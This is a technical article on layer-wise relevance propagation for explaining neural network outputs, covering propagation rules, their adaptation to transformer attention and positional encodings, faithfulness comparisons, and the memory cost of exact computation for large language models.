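# Memory-efficient approximation of layer-wise relevance propagation

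## What relevance propagation computes

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network. It takes the score for that output, such as an image classifier's score for "castle", and divides it among the units one layer down, then among the units below those, until every pixel of the image has a share. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers. Researchers have since applied it to recurrent networks and clustering, as Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* recounts, and to language models. The division at each layer uses numbers that the network computed while producing the output. Those numbers have to stay in memory until the division reaches them, and for a very large model they may not fit.

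### Networks and attributions

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a collection of units. A unit multiplies the value of each unit below it by a number called a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. Many units also add a constant, the bias, before applying the function. The function's output is the unit's activation. A common function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive sum as it is and turns a negative one into zero. Training sets the weights and biases, and an explanation method does not change them.

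The forward pass computes all the activations, from the input to the output. A backward pass visits the same layers in reverse. In training, the backward pass computes derivatives, which measure how much the output would change for a small change in each weight or activation. LRP also needs a backward pass, but it passes portions of the output score down the layers instead of derivatives.

An attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to one output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines an attribution method formally as one that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$ and one chosen output and returns $N$ numbers, one per input feature. The features may be pixels, for example. In a language model, they may be tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output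 is usually a logit, the raw score of one candidate for the next token.

People want such scores mainly to check what a model relies on. For example, a medical imaging model trained on limited data may pick up on artifacts of image quality that correlate with the diagnosis (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*). A heatmap of pixel scores can expose this before anyone uses the model on patients. A more recent use is debugging language models that produce a wrong token. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used LRP to score how much each prompt token contributed to the difference between the wrong token's logit and that of a correct alternative. The scores gave useful hints about some failures but not others, and the team could find a clean pair of wrong and right tokens in only 17 to 41 percent of failures,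 depending on the benchmark.

### The basic rule

Take two neighbouring layers, and let $j$ run over the units of the lower one and $k$ over the units of the upper one. Write $a_j$ for the activation of unit $j$, $w_{jk}$ for the weight from $j$ to $k$, and $R_k$ for the relevance of unit $k$, meaning the part of the output score that LRP has assigned to it. The basic propagation rule, which later work calls LRP-0, is

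$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}} \, R_k .$$

The numerator of the fraction is what unit $j$ added to the sum at unit $k$, and the denominator is that whole sum, so the fraction is $j$'s share of the sum. Multiplying it by $R_k$ gives the relevance that $j$ receives from $k$, which Bach and colleagues call a message. The relevance of $j$ is the total of the messages it receives. At the top of the network, the chosen output starts with relevance equal to its score, and all other outputs start with zero. The rule fails when a denominator is zero or close to it, which is one of several reasons why practitioners also use other rules.

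The shares of any one unit sum to one, because the numerators add up to the denominator. Relevance therefore keeps the same total from layer to layer:

$$\sum_j R_j = \sum_k R_k \sum_j \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}} = \sum_k R_k .$$

This property is called conservation. When it holds at every layer, the input scores sum to the output score. Samek and colleagues compare it to Kirchhoff's law for electrical circuits, by which the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) point out in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* that conservation lets one add up scores over groups of inputs, such as the three colour channels of a pixel. One can also measure how far a classifier depends on the background by adding up the scores inside an object's outline and, separately, those outside it.

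Conservation alone does not make an explanation sensible, however. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many formulas can satisfy, and they give a formula that conserves relevance but is still misleading. It divides relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution, so every input's relevance has the same sign as the output, even if its contribution had the opposite sign. LRP-0 avoids this by keeping the signs of the contributions. A unit whose contribution has the opposite sign to the sum gets a negative share, and the other shares then add up to more than one.

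### A small network

An invented network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output is enough to see all of this at work. The inputs are $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$. The hidden units are ReLUs without biases:

$$h_1 = 2x_1 + x_2 = 4, \qquad h_2 = 3x_1 - x_2 = 1, \qquad y = h_1 + 2h_2 = 6 .$$

The output starts with relevance 6. The hidden units $h_1$ and $h_2$ contribute 4 and 2 to its sum, so they receive 4/6 and 2/6 of the relevance, which is 4 and 2.

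One layer down, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each contributed 2 to $h_1$, so each receives half of its 4 units of relevance. Their contributions to $h_2$ are 3 and −2, which sum to 1, so their shares are also 3 and −2. Since $h_2$ has a relevance of 2, $x_1$ receives 6 from it and $x_2$ receives −4. Adding up the messages gives $x_1$ a relevance of 2 + 6 = 8 and $x_2$ a relevance of 2 − 4 = −2.

| Layer | Values | Relevance | Total |
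|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $y = 6$ | 6 | 6 |
| Hidden units | $h_1 = 4$, $h_2 = 1$ | 4 and 2 | 6 |
| Inputs | $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 2$ | 8 and −2 | 6 |

The absolute-value formula would divide the relevance of $h_2$ into 1.2 for $x_1$ and 0.8 for $x_2$. The total would still be 2, but $x_2$ would receive positive relevance even though it lowered $h_2$.

Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers $y$ from 6 to 2, a fall of 4 rather than the 8 that $x_1$ receives as relevance, because the sum at $h_2$ becomes negative and the ReLU turns it into zero. Setting $x_2$ to zero raises $y$ to 8, which does match its relevance of −2. Occlusion, a rival family of attribution methods, uses these differences as its scores, here 4 and −2, which do not sum to the output. Conservation does not guarantee that relevance predicts the effect of removing inputs, so how well it does (its faithfulness) has to be measured.

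### The same numbers from the gradient

A shorter method, called gradient times input, gives the same relevances as LRP-0 in this example. Both hidden units are active, so substituting them into the output gives $y = (2x_1 + x_2) + 2(3x_1 - x_2) = 8x_1 - x_2$. The derivatives of $y$ with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 8 and −1, and multiplying each by the value of its input gives 8 and −2.

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) show in *Not Just a Black Box* why the two methods agree. When one applies the rule to two layers in a row, each middle unit's activation appears in the numerator of the share it receives from above and in the denominator of the shares it gives to the units below, so it cancels. The output's score likewise cancels against the relevance it started with. This leaves the input's value times a sum, over the middle units, of the products of the weights leading from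 the input to the output. That sum is the derivative of the output with respect to the input. The argument also holds for inactive ReLUs, because their activation and derivative are both zero and neither method sends anything through them.

The cancellation requires the denominator to equal the unit's activation. This holds for an active ReLU without a bias, because the ReLU leaves its sum unchanged. Other functions change the sum. Ancona and colleagues show that LRP then still amounts to the input times a kind of derivative, but at each unit with sum $z$ and function $f$, the ratio $f(z)/z$ replaces the true slope $f'(z)$. The two are equal for a ReLU. For a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with the value 0.5 at zero, the ratio can become enormous when $z$ is close to zero. In their experiments, the attributions then concentrated on a few features and were no longer meaningful.

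Biases cause a milder discrepancy. Suppose $h_1$ in the small network had a bias of 1. Then $h_1 = 5$ and $y = 7$, while the derivatives stay at 8 and −1, so gradient times input still gives 8 and −2, which add up to one less than the output. LRP-0 as written above divides the extra 1 between the inputs, giving relevances of 8.5 and −1.5. Many implementations instead include the bias in the denominator, which assigns the extra 1 to the bias and returns the inputs' relevances to 8 and −2. Under that convention, the token scores of a language model add up to the logit only if all biases are zero. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, suggest setting them to zero to test whether an LRP program is correct.

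Without biases, there is also a direct argument that gradient times input sums to the output. As Montavon and colleagues note, a ReLU network of this kind satisfies $f(tx) = t f(x)$ for any $t \geq 0$, so doubling the inputs doubles the output. Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ and setting $t = 1$ gives $\sum_i x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i = f(x)$, which *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) states as a proposition. The gradient alone lacks this property. It describes how the output would change, and Montavon and colleagues distinguish what would make an image more or less of a car from the more basic question of what makes it a car.

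The equivalence matters for memory because it shows that LRP resembles ordinary backpropagation, whose memory needs engineers have studied for years. The code in *Tutorial* (Montavon, 2016) computes each layer in four steps. It finds the sums $z_k$, divides to get $s_k = R_k / z_k$, carries these back through the weights as $c_j = \sum_k w_{jk} s_k$, and multiplies to get $R_j = a_j c_j$. For the lower layer of the small network, the sums are 4 and 1, the quotients are 1 and 2, and the third step gives 8 and −1, which is the gradient. The final step multiplies by the inputs. The first and last steps both need the activations $a_j$, so the program saves every layer's activations in a list during the forward pass and reads them again during the backward pass. The implementation in *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) also retrieves activations from values saved during the forward pass.

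### Memory and runtime

Large networks run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with a fixed amount of fast memory. According to *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026), training fills that memory with four kinds of data: the model's parameters (its weights and biases), a gradient for each parameter, the running statistics of the optimizer that adjusts the parameters, and the activations. Running a finished model, called inference, takes much less memory. *Low-Memory Neural Network Training* (2019) finds that, of the large items, training and inference share only the parameters. Inference needs activations only for the layers still to come, whereas training has to keep most of them for the backward pass, as *MONET* (2026) explains. LRP needs more memory than inference but less than training. It doesn't change the parameters, so it needs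 neither their gradients nor an optimizer, but its backward pass needs the stored activations. The relevance scores take little memory because a program can drop one layer's scores once it has those of the next. The stored activations take more, and their size depends on the model, the number of inputs the GPU processes at once and the length of each input, as *A Primer on Matrix Subspace Optimization* (2026) describes for training.

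A computation fails if at any moment it needs more memory than the GPU has, whereas a longer runtime only delays the result. A program can often reduce one by increasing the other. For example, it can discard the activations of some layers during the forward pass and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. This lowers peak memory use and leaves the relevances unchanged, but some layers run twice. A program can also use more memory to save time. To trace relevance between all positions of two layers, Tan and colleagues would have needed one backward pass for each of $n$ positions. They packed $B$ positions into each pass, which cut the number of passes to about $n/B$ but required holding $B$ copies of the lower layer's activations. Occlusion is near the opposite extreme, with low memory use and a long runtime, because it stores no activations for a backward pass but runs the network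 again for every image patch it tests.

On VGG-16, an image network that is small by current standards, Samek and colleagues produced about 204 LRP explanations per second, against 2.4 with occlusion, and one LRP explanation took roughly three times as long as a forward pass. Exact LRP could have run ten times slower in that test and still been faster than occlusion. Large language models are a harder case. Tan and colleagues used only models with fewer than 8 billion parameters, citing limited computing resources. When the exact backward pass does not fit in memory, can one still compute the relevances by taking more time, or at least estimate them accurately enough to be useful?

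## Propagation rules and their extension to transformers

Practitioners seldom use LRP-0 throughout a deep network, because it follows the gradient closely, and the gradient can change so erratically between similar inputs that the heatmap is noisy. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues therefore reserve LRP-0 for simple functions, such as the topmost layers of an image classifier, and use other rules in the layers below. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, also contain operations that are not weighted sums, which LRP-0 does not cover.

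### Rules for weighted sums

The epsilon rule changes only the denominator. If $z_k$ is the sum at unit $k$, including any bias, then

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(z_k)} \, R_k .$$

The small positive number $\epsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero. It also dampens units whose positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because each unit passes on only the fraction $|z_k| / (|z_k| + \epsilon)$ of its relevance. In the earlier small network, with an exaggerated $\epsilon$ of 1 in the lower layer, the unit $h_1$, whose sum is 4, passes on four fifths of its relevance, while $h_2$, whose sum is 1, passes on half. The inputs receive 4.6 and −0.4 instead of 8 and −2, so 1.8 of the original 6 is lost.

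The gamma rule reduces noise by giving extra weight to positive contributions:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} (w_{j'k} + \gamma w_{j'k}^+)} \, R_k , \qquad w^+ = \max(0, w) .$$

The $\gamma$ rule suits layers whose inputs are never negative, such as the outputs of ReLUs. In their chapter, Samek and colleagues recommend it for convolutional layers, which detect the same small patterns everywhere in an image. After many such layers, one pixel's positive effect is hard to separate from its neighbour's negative effect, so it is more practical to credit the pixels as a group. With $\gamma = 1$, the contributions to $h_2$ change from 3 and −2 to 6 and −2, so the shares become 1.5 and −0.5, and the inputs of the small network receive 5 and 1.

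With the alpha-beta rule, one sets the balance between positive and negative contributions directly:

$$R_j = \alpha \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}^+}{z_k^+} \, R_k \; - \; \beta \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}^-}{z_k^-} \, R_k , \qquad \alpha = 1 + \beta ,$$

where $z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$ is the contribution of unit $j$ to unit $k$. A plus or minus sign in the exponent keeps only the positive or only the negative contributions, and $z_k^+$ and $z_k^-$ are their totals at unit $k$. If $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, then $x_1$ receives 4 from $h_2$ and $x_2$ receives −2, in place of 6 and −4. A unit passes on exactly its own relevance as long as it has contributions of both signs.

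Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the positive-only rule, or z-plus, which the gamma rule also approaches as $\gamma$ grows:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{(a_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_{j'} (a_{j'} w_{j'k})^+} \, R_k .$$

All shares now lie between 0 and 1, so they cannot cancel or grow without bound. In the small network, $h_1$ still divides its 4 equally between the inputs, but $h_2$ passes its whole 2 to $x_1$. The inputs receive 4 and 2 instead of 8 and −2. The total is still 6, but $x_2$ now gets a positive score even though setting it to zero raises the output.

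These formulas began as heuristics, but a framework called deep Taylor decomposition justifies most of them. It treats a unit's relevance as its activation times a constant $c_k$ and expands this expression around a reference point $\tilde{a}$, an alternative set of activations in the layer below. Unit $j$ then receives $(a_j - \tilde{a}_j) w_{jk} c_k$. A reference point at zero yields LRP-0. Multiplying all activations by $\epsilon / (a_k + \epsilon)$ to get the reference point yields the epsilon rule, and shrinking the inputs with positive weights more than the others yields the gamma rule. Samek and colleagues argue that zero is far from any real data, so LRP-0 brings irrelevant factors into the explanation. The framework makes each rule's assumption explicit, but someone still has to choose the reference point. In practice people mix rules, using epsilon near the output of an image classifier,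 gamma or z-plus in the convolutional layers, and a special rule for pixels that accounts for their lowest and highest possible values.

### The parts of a transformer that break the basic rule

A transformer holds one vector of activations per token and updates these vectors layer by layer. Most of the work consists of weighted sums. The exceptions are mainly in the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and in the normalisation steps around them. An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. With these as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, it computes

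$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left( \frac{Q K^\top}{\sqrt{d}} \right), \qquad O = A V ,$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. The softmax turns each row of scores $x$ into positive weights $s_i = e^{x_i} / \sum_j e^{x_j}$ that sum to one. The entry $A_{ji}$ is the weight that token $j$ gives to token $i$, and row $j$ of $O$ is the average of the values under those weights.

LRP-0 requires one factor of every product to be a fixed weight, but both factors of $AV$ and of $QK^\top$ depend on the input. The softmax is not a sum of contributions. Normalisation layers divide a vector by a statistic of that same vector. LayerNorm subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, and the simpler RMSNorm divides by the root mean square. Positional encodings, which represent each token's position, cause a different problem because some relevance flows to them instead of to the tokens.

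Gradient times input can be computed for all these operations, but the attributions no longer sum to the output. The scaling argument used earlier for ReLU networks shows why. Multiplying both factors of a product by $t$ multiplies the result by $t^2$, and differentiating at $t = 1$ gives attributions that sum to twice the output. Scaling the input of a normalisation layer leaves its output unchanged, so its attributions sum to zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derive the exact loss for LayerNorm, which adds a small constant to the variance for stability. The fraction of relevance retained is that constant divided by the sum of the variance and the constant. With a variance of 1 and a constant of $10^{-6}$, this is about one millionth. For attention, they find that the error depends on the covariance between the attention scores and the token vectors, so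 gradient times input can give some attention heads too much weight and others too little.

### CP-LRP and AttnLRP

Ali and colleagues repair both faults by treating the troublesome quantities as constants while computing the explanation. In their method, now known as CP-LRP (for "conservative propagation"), the attention weights $A$ act as the fixed weights of a linear layer. The basic rule then applies to the values:

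$$R(V_{ip}) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{O_{jp}} \, R(O_{jp}) .$$

Queries and keys receive no relevance, so the softmax needs no propagation rule. The standard deviation in LayerNorm is also treated as a constant, so LayerNorm only subtracts the mean and multiplies by a fixed factor, both of which are linear operations.

CP-LRP can tell which tokens supplied the values but not which ones caused the model to attend to them. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, therefore send relevance through the attention weights as well. Their rule for a product of $N$ factors gives each factor $1/N$ of the relevance. They derive this equal split from Shapley values, a scheme from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. For the matrix product $O = AV$, they first divide the relevance of $O_{jp}$ among the terms $A_{ji} V_{ip}$ by the epsilon rule and then halve each part:

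$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\, O_{jp} + \epsilon} \, R(O_{jp}) .$$

The relevance of $V_{ip}$ has the same form, with the sum running over $j$. The product of queries and keys gets the same treatment.

Between the two products lies the softmax. A first-order expansion at the actual scores gives

$$R(x_i) = x_i \Big( R(s_i) - s_i \sum_j R(s_j) \Big) .$$

This rule does not conserve relevance. Suppose two scores of 1.1 and 0 produce weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the first weight has a relevance of 4 and the second has 0. The first score then receives 1.1 × (4 − 3) = 1.1 and the second receives 0, so 2.9 of the 4 is lost. Achtibat and colleagues accept this loss because a softmax over $N$ zeros returns $1/N$ rather than zero, as if it had a bias, and a bias may absorb relevance. They report that several earlier variants, which forced the softmax to conserve relevance, could become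 numerically unstable.

Relevance passes unchanged through an activation function, which has only one input to receive it, and through the division in a normalisation layer. AttnLRP agrees with CP-LRP here, although Achtibat and colleagues derive the normalisation rule from a Taylor expansion at zero instead of treating the divisor as a constant. They use the epsilon rule for linear layers and add the gamma rule only in vision transformers, because they saw no noise in language models.

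Arras and colleagues tested how well AttnLRP and CP-LRP picked out the subject of a verb. AttnLRP did better on the BERT and Llama 3 models but worse on GPT-2, and the researchers could not explain why.

### The rules as a modified gradient

A program can apply each rule explicitly, layer by layer, but it is simpler to use the automatic differentiation built into libraries such as PyTorch. Ali and colleagues described this method for CP-LRP. Arras and colleagues proved, rule by rule, that it is equivalent to applying the rules explicitly, and extended the method to AttnLRP.

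The backward pass propagates the ratio $g_i = R_i / a_i$ instead of the relevance $R_i$. At the chosen output, relevance equals the score, so the ratio is 1, the same value that starts a gradient computation. Linear layers need no change because LRP-0 already agrees with gradient times input there. Dividing the rule by $a_j$ gives $g_j = \sum_k w_{jk} \, g_k$, which is the ordinary chain rule. This form does not divide by the sum $z_k$, so it needs no stabiliser and computes the epsilon rule with $\epsilon = 0$.

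Relevance should pass unchanged through an activation function $f$ with input $z$ and output $f(z)$, so the ratio has to change by the factor $f(z)/z$, which replaces the true slope $f'(z)$. This factor became enormous for the sigmoid, but it doesn't for the functions common in language models. SiLU, for example, is $z$ times the sigmoid of $z$, so the factor is the sigmoid itself and stays between 0 and 1. The documentation for LXT, AttnLRP's software, uses this method in *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?* to derive the relevances of a block of two linear layers and a SiLU, where only the SiLU's derivative has to change.

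A stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a computed number as a constant during differentiation, can change a derivative without changing the model's output. In the following table, square brackets mark the quantities under a stop-gradient, and $z^+$ is the sum of a unit's positive contributions, including a positive bias. Every expression has the same value as the original operation but a different derivative.

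| Operation | How to write it | Rule that results |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | $z \cdot [f(z)/z]$ | Relevance passes unchanged |
| Attention weight times value, CP-LRP | $[a] \cdot v$ | All relevance to the value |
| Product of two activations, AttnLRP | $\tfrac{1}{2} ab + [\tfrac{1}{2} ab]$ | Half to each factor |
| LayerNorm | (input − mean) / [standard deviation] | Linear layer |
| Softmax, AttnLRP | As usual | The softmax rule above |
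| Linear layer with z-plus | $z^+ \cdot [z / z^+]$ | Positive contributions only |

The softmax needs no change because AttnLRP's rule for it is already gradient times input. The derivative of a softmax weight is $s_i(1 - s_i)$ with respect to its own score and $-s_i s_j$ with respect to the others, and inserting $R(s_j) = s_j g_j$ into the chain rule gives the formula of Achtibat and colleagues. Once the backward pass reaches the input, the program multiplies each coordinate of a token's vector by its modified gradient and sums the products to get the token's relevance score.

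With this form, Arras and colleagues computed AttnLRP 1.5 to 2 times as fast as LXT's original code, which computed relevances explicitly. The form also affects which activations the software has to store. LXT has since adopted the method. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies it to forecasting models, averaging the absolute relevances over many examples to estimate how strongly each variable influences the forecast.

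Some LRP software departs further from the gradient. *Always Keep Your Promises* defines rules for 47 elementary operations, which let its program handle 15 quite different architectures without architecture-specific code. For an addition $a + b$, its rule divides relevance in proportion to $|a|$ and $|b|$, whereas the modified gradient uses the signed values. If the terms are 3 and −2 and the relevance is 1, the first method gives 0.6 and 0.4 and the second gives 3 and −2. Reporting that LRP was used on a transformer therefore does not specify how relevance was computed.

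### Dependence on how the function is written

The same rule can also give different answers for the same function, depending on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so that $y = 24$. If a program computes $(x_1 x_2) x_3$, the equal split gives 12 to $x_3$ and 6 each to $x_1$ and $x_2$. If it computes $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$, $x_1$ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each.

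| Computation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1 x_2)\, x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Effect of setting the input to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 |

A single operation with three factors would give 8 to each. Unmodified gradient times input gives 24 to each under any grouping, but those scores sum to 72. Halving therefore restores conservation but makes the result depend on the grouping.

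You et al. call this a violation of implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function should receive the same explanation. Earlier work found violations involving ReLUs and batch normalisation, a layer common in image networks. The standard remedy for batch normalisation is to merge it with the neighbouring linear layer before running LRP. No such remedy exists yet for products of activations.

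To test how much grouping matters on real data, You and colleagues trained two small softmax-free attention networks to recognise handwritten digits. The networks shared their weights and computed the same function, one as $(QK^\top)V$ and the other as $Q(K^\top V)$, yet AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79. This shows that the equal split is a convention rather than a property of the function. The experiment gives little evidence of how often the problem arises in practice, because the softmax in an ordinary transformer sits between the two products and rules out this particular regrouping.

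Their second experiment used a standard model, the 12-layer BERT-base, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences from the SST dataset and of longer film reviews from IMDB. They compared each method's relevance scores with leave-one-out scores, a form of occlusion that masks one token at a time and records how far the output falls. On SST, CP-LRP had a correlation of 0.52 with the leave-one-out scores, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. On IMDB the correlations were almost equal, at 0.26 for CP-LRP and 0.25 for AttnLRP. When You and colleagues switched from AttnLRP's treatment to CP-LRP's in one layer at a time, agreement with leave-one-out improved most in the middle and later layers.

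They conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. They argue that when several scores are large but similar, the attention weights look nearly uniform and a local derivative misses the large effect of removing one token. This is plausible, but switching to CP-LRP removes both the softmax rule and the equal split between weights and values, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributes to the error.

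Leave-one-out is also a questionable standard. You et al. ran a second test that removes many tokens in order of their scores and measures the gap between removing the least relevant first and removing the most relevant first, where a larger gap is better. On SST, AttnLRP reached 0.83, CP-LRP 0.79 and leave-one-out 0.78. On IMDB the figures were 6.36, 6.75 and 3.14, respectively. Many words in a long review may express the same opinion, so removing any one changes little and leave-one-out underrates them all. Achtibat et al. do not appear to have published a reply. The best evidence for AttnLRP is the subject-verb test of Arras et al., in which it beat CP-LRP on BERT too. Which rule is more faithful seems to depend on how a token's contribution is defined. BERT is also a small model by current standards.

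### Relevance of position

Both methods leave out positional encodings. Attention alone ignores word order, so a transformer needs another way to represent it. Some models add a position vector $P_i$ to each token's vector $E_i$ at the input. Many recent language models, including the LLaMA and Qwen families, use rotary encoding, which rotates every query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that LRP methods for transformers had reported only the relevance of the tokens' content and dropped the rest. In three sizes of DeiT, an image transformer, the dropped part was 17, 22 and 9 percent of the total relevance.

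They also construct a case in which the omission makes the explanation fail completely. In a one-layer model whose queries and keys are all zero and whose values come only from a bias, the output depends on position alone, but the existing rules give every token a score of zero.

Their method, PA-LRP, treats each input as a pair of a token and a position. For encodings added at the input, the epsilon rule divides relevance between the two terms:

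$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \epsilon} \, R(P_i + E_i) .$$

For rotary encoding, PA-LRP treats the rotation matrix as one factor of a product and assigns it half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. This happens in every layer, so each layer has its own positional scores. At the end, PA-LRP adds the positive parts of all these scores to the positive part of the token's own score. Bakish and colleagues prove that their rules conserve relevance, but the final scores no longer sum to the output because this last step discards all negative values.

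PA-LRP's gains over AttnLRP vary. On a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model fine-tuned on film reviews, the error measured when adding tokens back in order of relevance fell from 7.63 to 6.52. For LLaMA 3 with 8 billion parameters, the same kind of error fell by about 8 percent on multiple-choice questions and 3 percent on next-token prediction. On DeiT, PA-LRP was better at identifying patches the model could do without, but in half of the comparisons it was slightly worse at identifying the most important ones. The positional scores alone did about as well as AttnLRP, and on multiple-choice questions they had a slightly lower error than the full method. The positional scores evidently contain much of the information about relevance, though adding them to the token scores does not always help.

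### Faults that an approximation inherits

An approximation of LRP estimates the relevance values that the chosen rule would give, so it also reproduces the rule's flaws. Suppose a program estimates relevance by random sampling with an unbiased estimator, one whose average over many draws equals the exact value. For the product of three inputs, more samples will bring the estimates closer to 6, 6 and 12 under one grouping and to 12, 6 and 6 under the other. Similarly, an estimator for AttnLRP will miss the relevance of position because AttnLRP itself does.

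This problem can be serious with the z-plus rule. For a given input, its backward pass multiplies the relevances at each layer by a matrix of non-negative shares. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) proves that, apart from special cases, a long chain of such matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting point into a multiple of the same pattern. In an invented example, many layers all have the z-plus shares of the small network's lower layer, where the first unit divides its relevance equally between the two units below and the second gives everything to the first. If one unit of relevance starts at the first unit of the top layer, the scores after five layers are 0.66 and 0.34. If it starts at the second, they are 0.69 and 0.31. The difference halves with every layer, so the heatmap soon stops depending on which output is being explained. With LRP-0's shares of 3 and −2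 at the second unit, the difference would instead grow by a factor of 2.5 per layer.

Heatmaps with this defect can still look convincing. According to *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), rules of this kind highlight recognisable objects and do well in tests that occlude the highlighted regions, yet their heatmaps barely change when random weights replace the trained ones. A sampled heatmap could match the exact z-plus result to three decimal places and still reveal almost nothing about why the model scored one class higher than another.

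## Where the memory goes in exact computation

An exact LRP program may hold in memory the model's weights, the activations from the forward pass, the attention matrices, and the messages between pairs of units. The messages need memory only if the program stores each one separately, but they can then take more memory than everything else.

### An account for 70 billion parameters

The largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion parameters in 80 layers and represents each token by a vector with a width of 8,192 numbers. Each layer has 64 attention heads, each with its own attention matrix, and a feed-forward block that expands each token's vector to an inner width of 28,672 and then shrinks it back. Suppose the prompt has 4,096 tokens and each number takes 2 bytes. The sizes in the table are calculated from these figures, not measured. A hidden state is one vector of width 8,192 per token, and an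 inner activation is one vector of width 28,672 per token.

| Data | Calculation (bytes) | One layer | All 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 70 billion × 2 | 1.7 GB | 140 GB |
| One hidden state | 4,096 × 8,192 × 2 | 67 MB | 5.4 GB |
| One inner activation | 4,096 × 28,672 × 2 | 235 MB | 18.8 GB |
| Attention matrices | 64 × 4,096 × 4,096 × 2 | 2.1 GB | 172 GB |

Eight of the arrays a layer computes have the size of a hidden state: the inputs and outputs of the two normalisation steps, the queries, the keys, the values, and the averaged values that attention returns. (In LLaMA 2 the keys and values are narrower, which saves a little memory.) Four more have the inner width: the feed-forward block's two expanded vectors, the result of applying an activation function to one of them, and the product of that result and the other vector. Storing all twelve arrays takes about 1.5 GB per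 layer, or 118 GB for the model. A program in the modified-gradient form can omit some of them, because a linear layer with fixed weights then needs no activations in the backward pass.

*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) derives a similar count for training. For $s$ tokens, $b$ prompts processed at once, width $h$ and $a$ heads, it finds

$$\text{bytes per layer} = sbh \left( 34 + \frac{5as}{h} \right) .$$

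With the dimensions above, the first term is 1.1 GB and the second, which covers the attention matrices, is 5.4 GB. The second is larger than the 2.1 GB in the table because training also stores data for dropout, which sets random activations to zero and is not used when computing an explanation. The first is smaller than 1.5 GB because the formula assumes a simpler feed-forward block.

Weights, stored activations and attention matrices take up about 430 GB. That is more than five 80 GB GPUs can hold, whereas the weights alone fit on two. The 172 GB for attention matrices is avoidable, because a program can compute and differentiate attention in blocks without forming the full matrix, as *Self-attention Does Not Need $O(n^2)$ Memory* (2021) describes. Recomputing activations instead of storing them reduces the 118 GB they take up.

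### Messages and how to avoid them

The matrix that expands a token's vector has 8,192 × 28,672 entries, or about 235 million weights. LRP computes one message per weight for every token. Storing the messages for a single token takes 470 MB, as much as the weight matrix itself. Storing them for all 4,096 tokens takes 1.9 TB, and every layer has three matrices of this size.

Researchers run into this problem when a method defines pairwise contributions explicitly. *READ* (2026) explains Mamba-type video classifiers, which process a sequence with a running state instead of attention. An earlier method for such models builds a matrix of every position's influence on every other, with a separate matrix for each of 768 channels in each of two reading directions. For a 16-frame clip, these matrices would take 56 GB for one block of the model and 1.3 TB for the whole model. For 32 frames, the whole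 model would need 5.3 TB. *READ* therefore leaves this method out of its comparison.

LRP can avoid the messages because nobody needs them individually to get the input scores. All the messages that unit $j$ receives contain the factor $a_j$, which can move outside their sum:

$$R_j = \sum_k a_j w_{jk} \frac{R_k}{z_k} = a_j \sum_k w_{jk} s_k , \qquad s_k = \frac{R_k}{z_k} .$$

What remains inside the sum is a product of a matrix and a vector. Montavon and colleagues accordingly write the four steps described earlier as operations on whole vectors: a forward product, a division, a backward product and a multiplication. They give them for z-plus, where $W_+$ is the weight matrix with its negative entries set to zero:

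$$z = W_+^\top a , \qquad s = R \oslash z , \qquad c = W_+ s , \qquad R' = a \odot c .$$

The symbols $\oslash$ and $\odot$ stand for entrywise division and multiplication, $R$ is the relevance of the upper layer, and $R'$ is the relevance of the lower layer.

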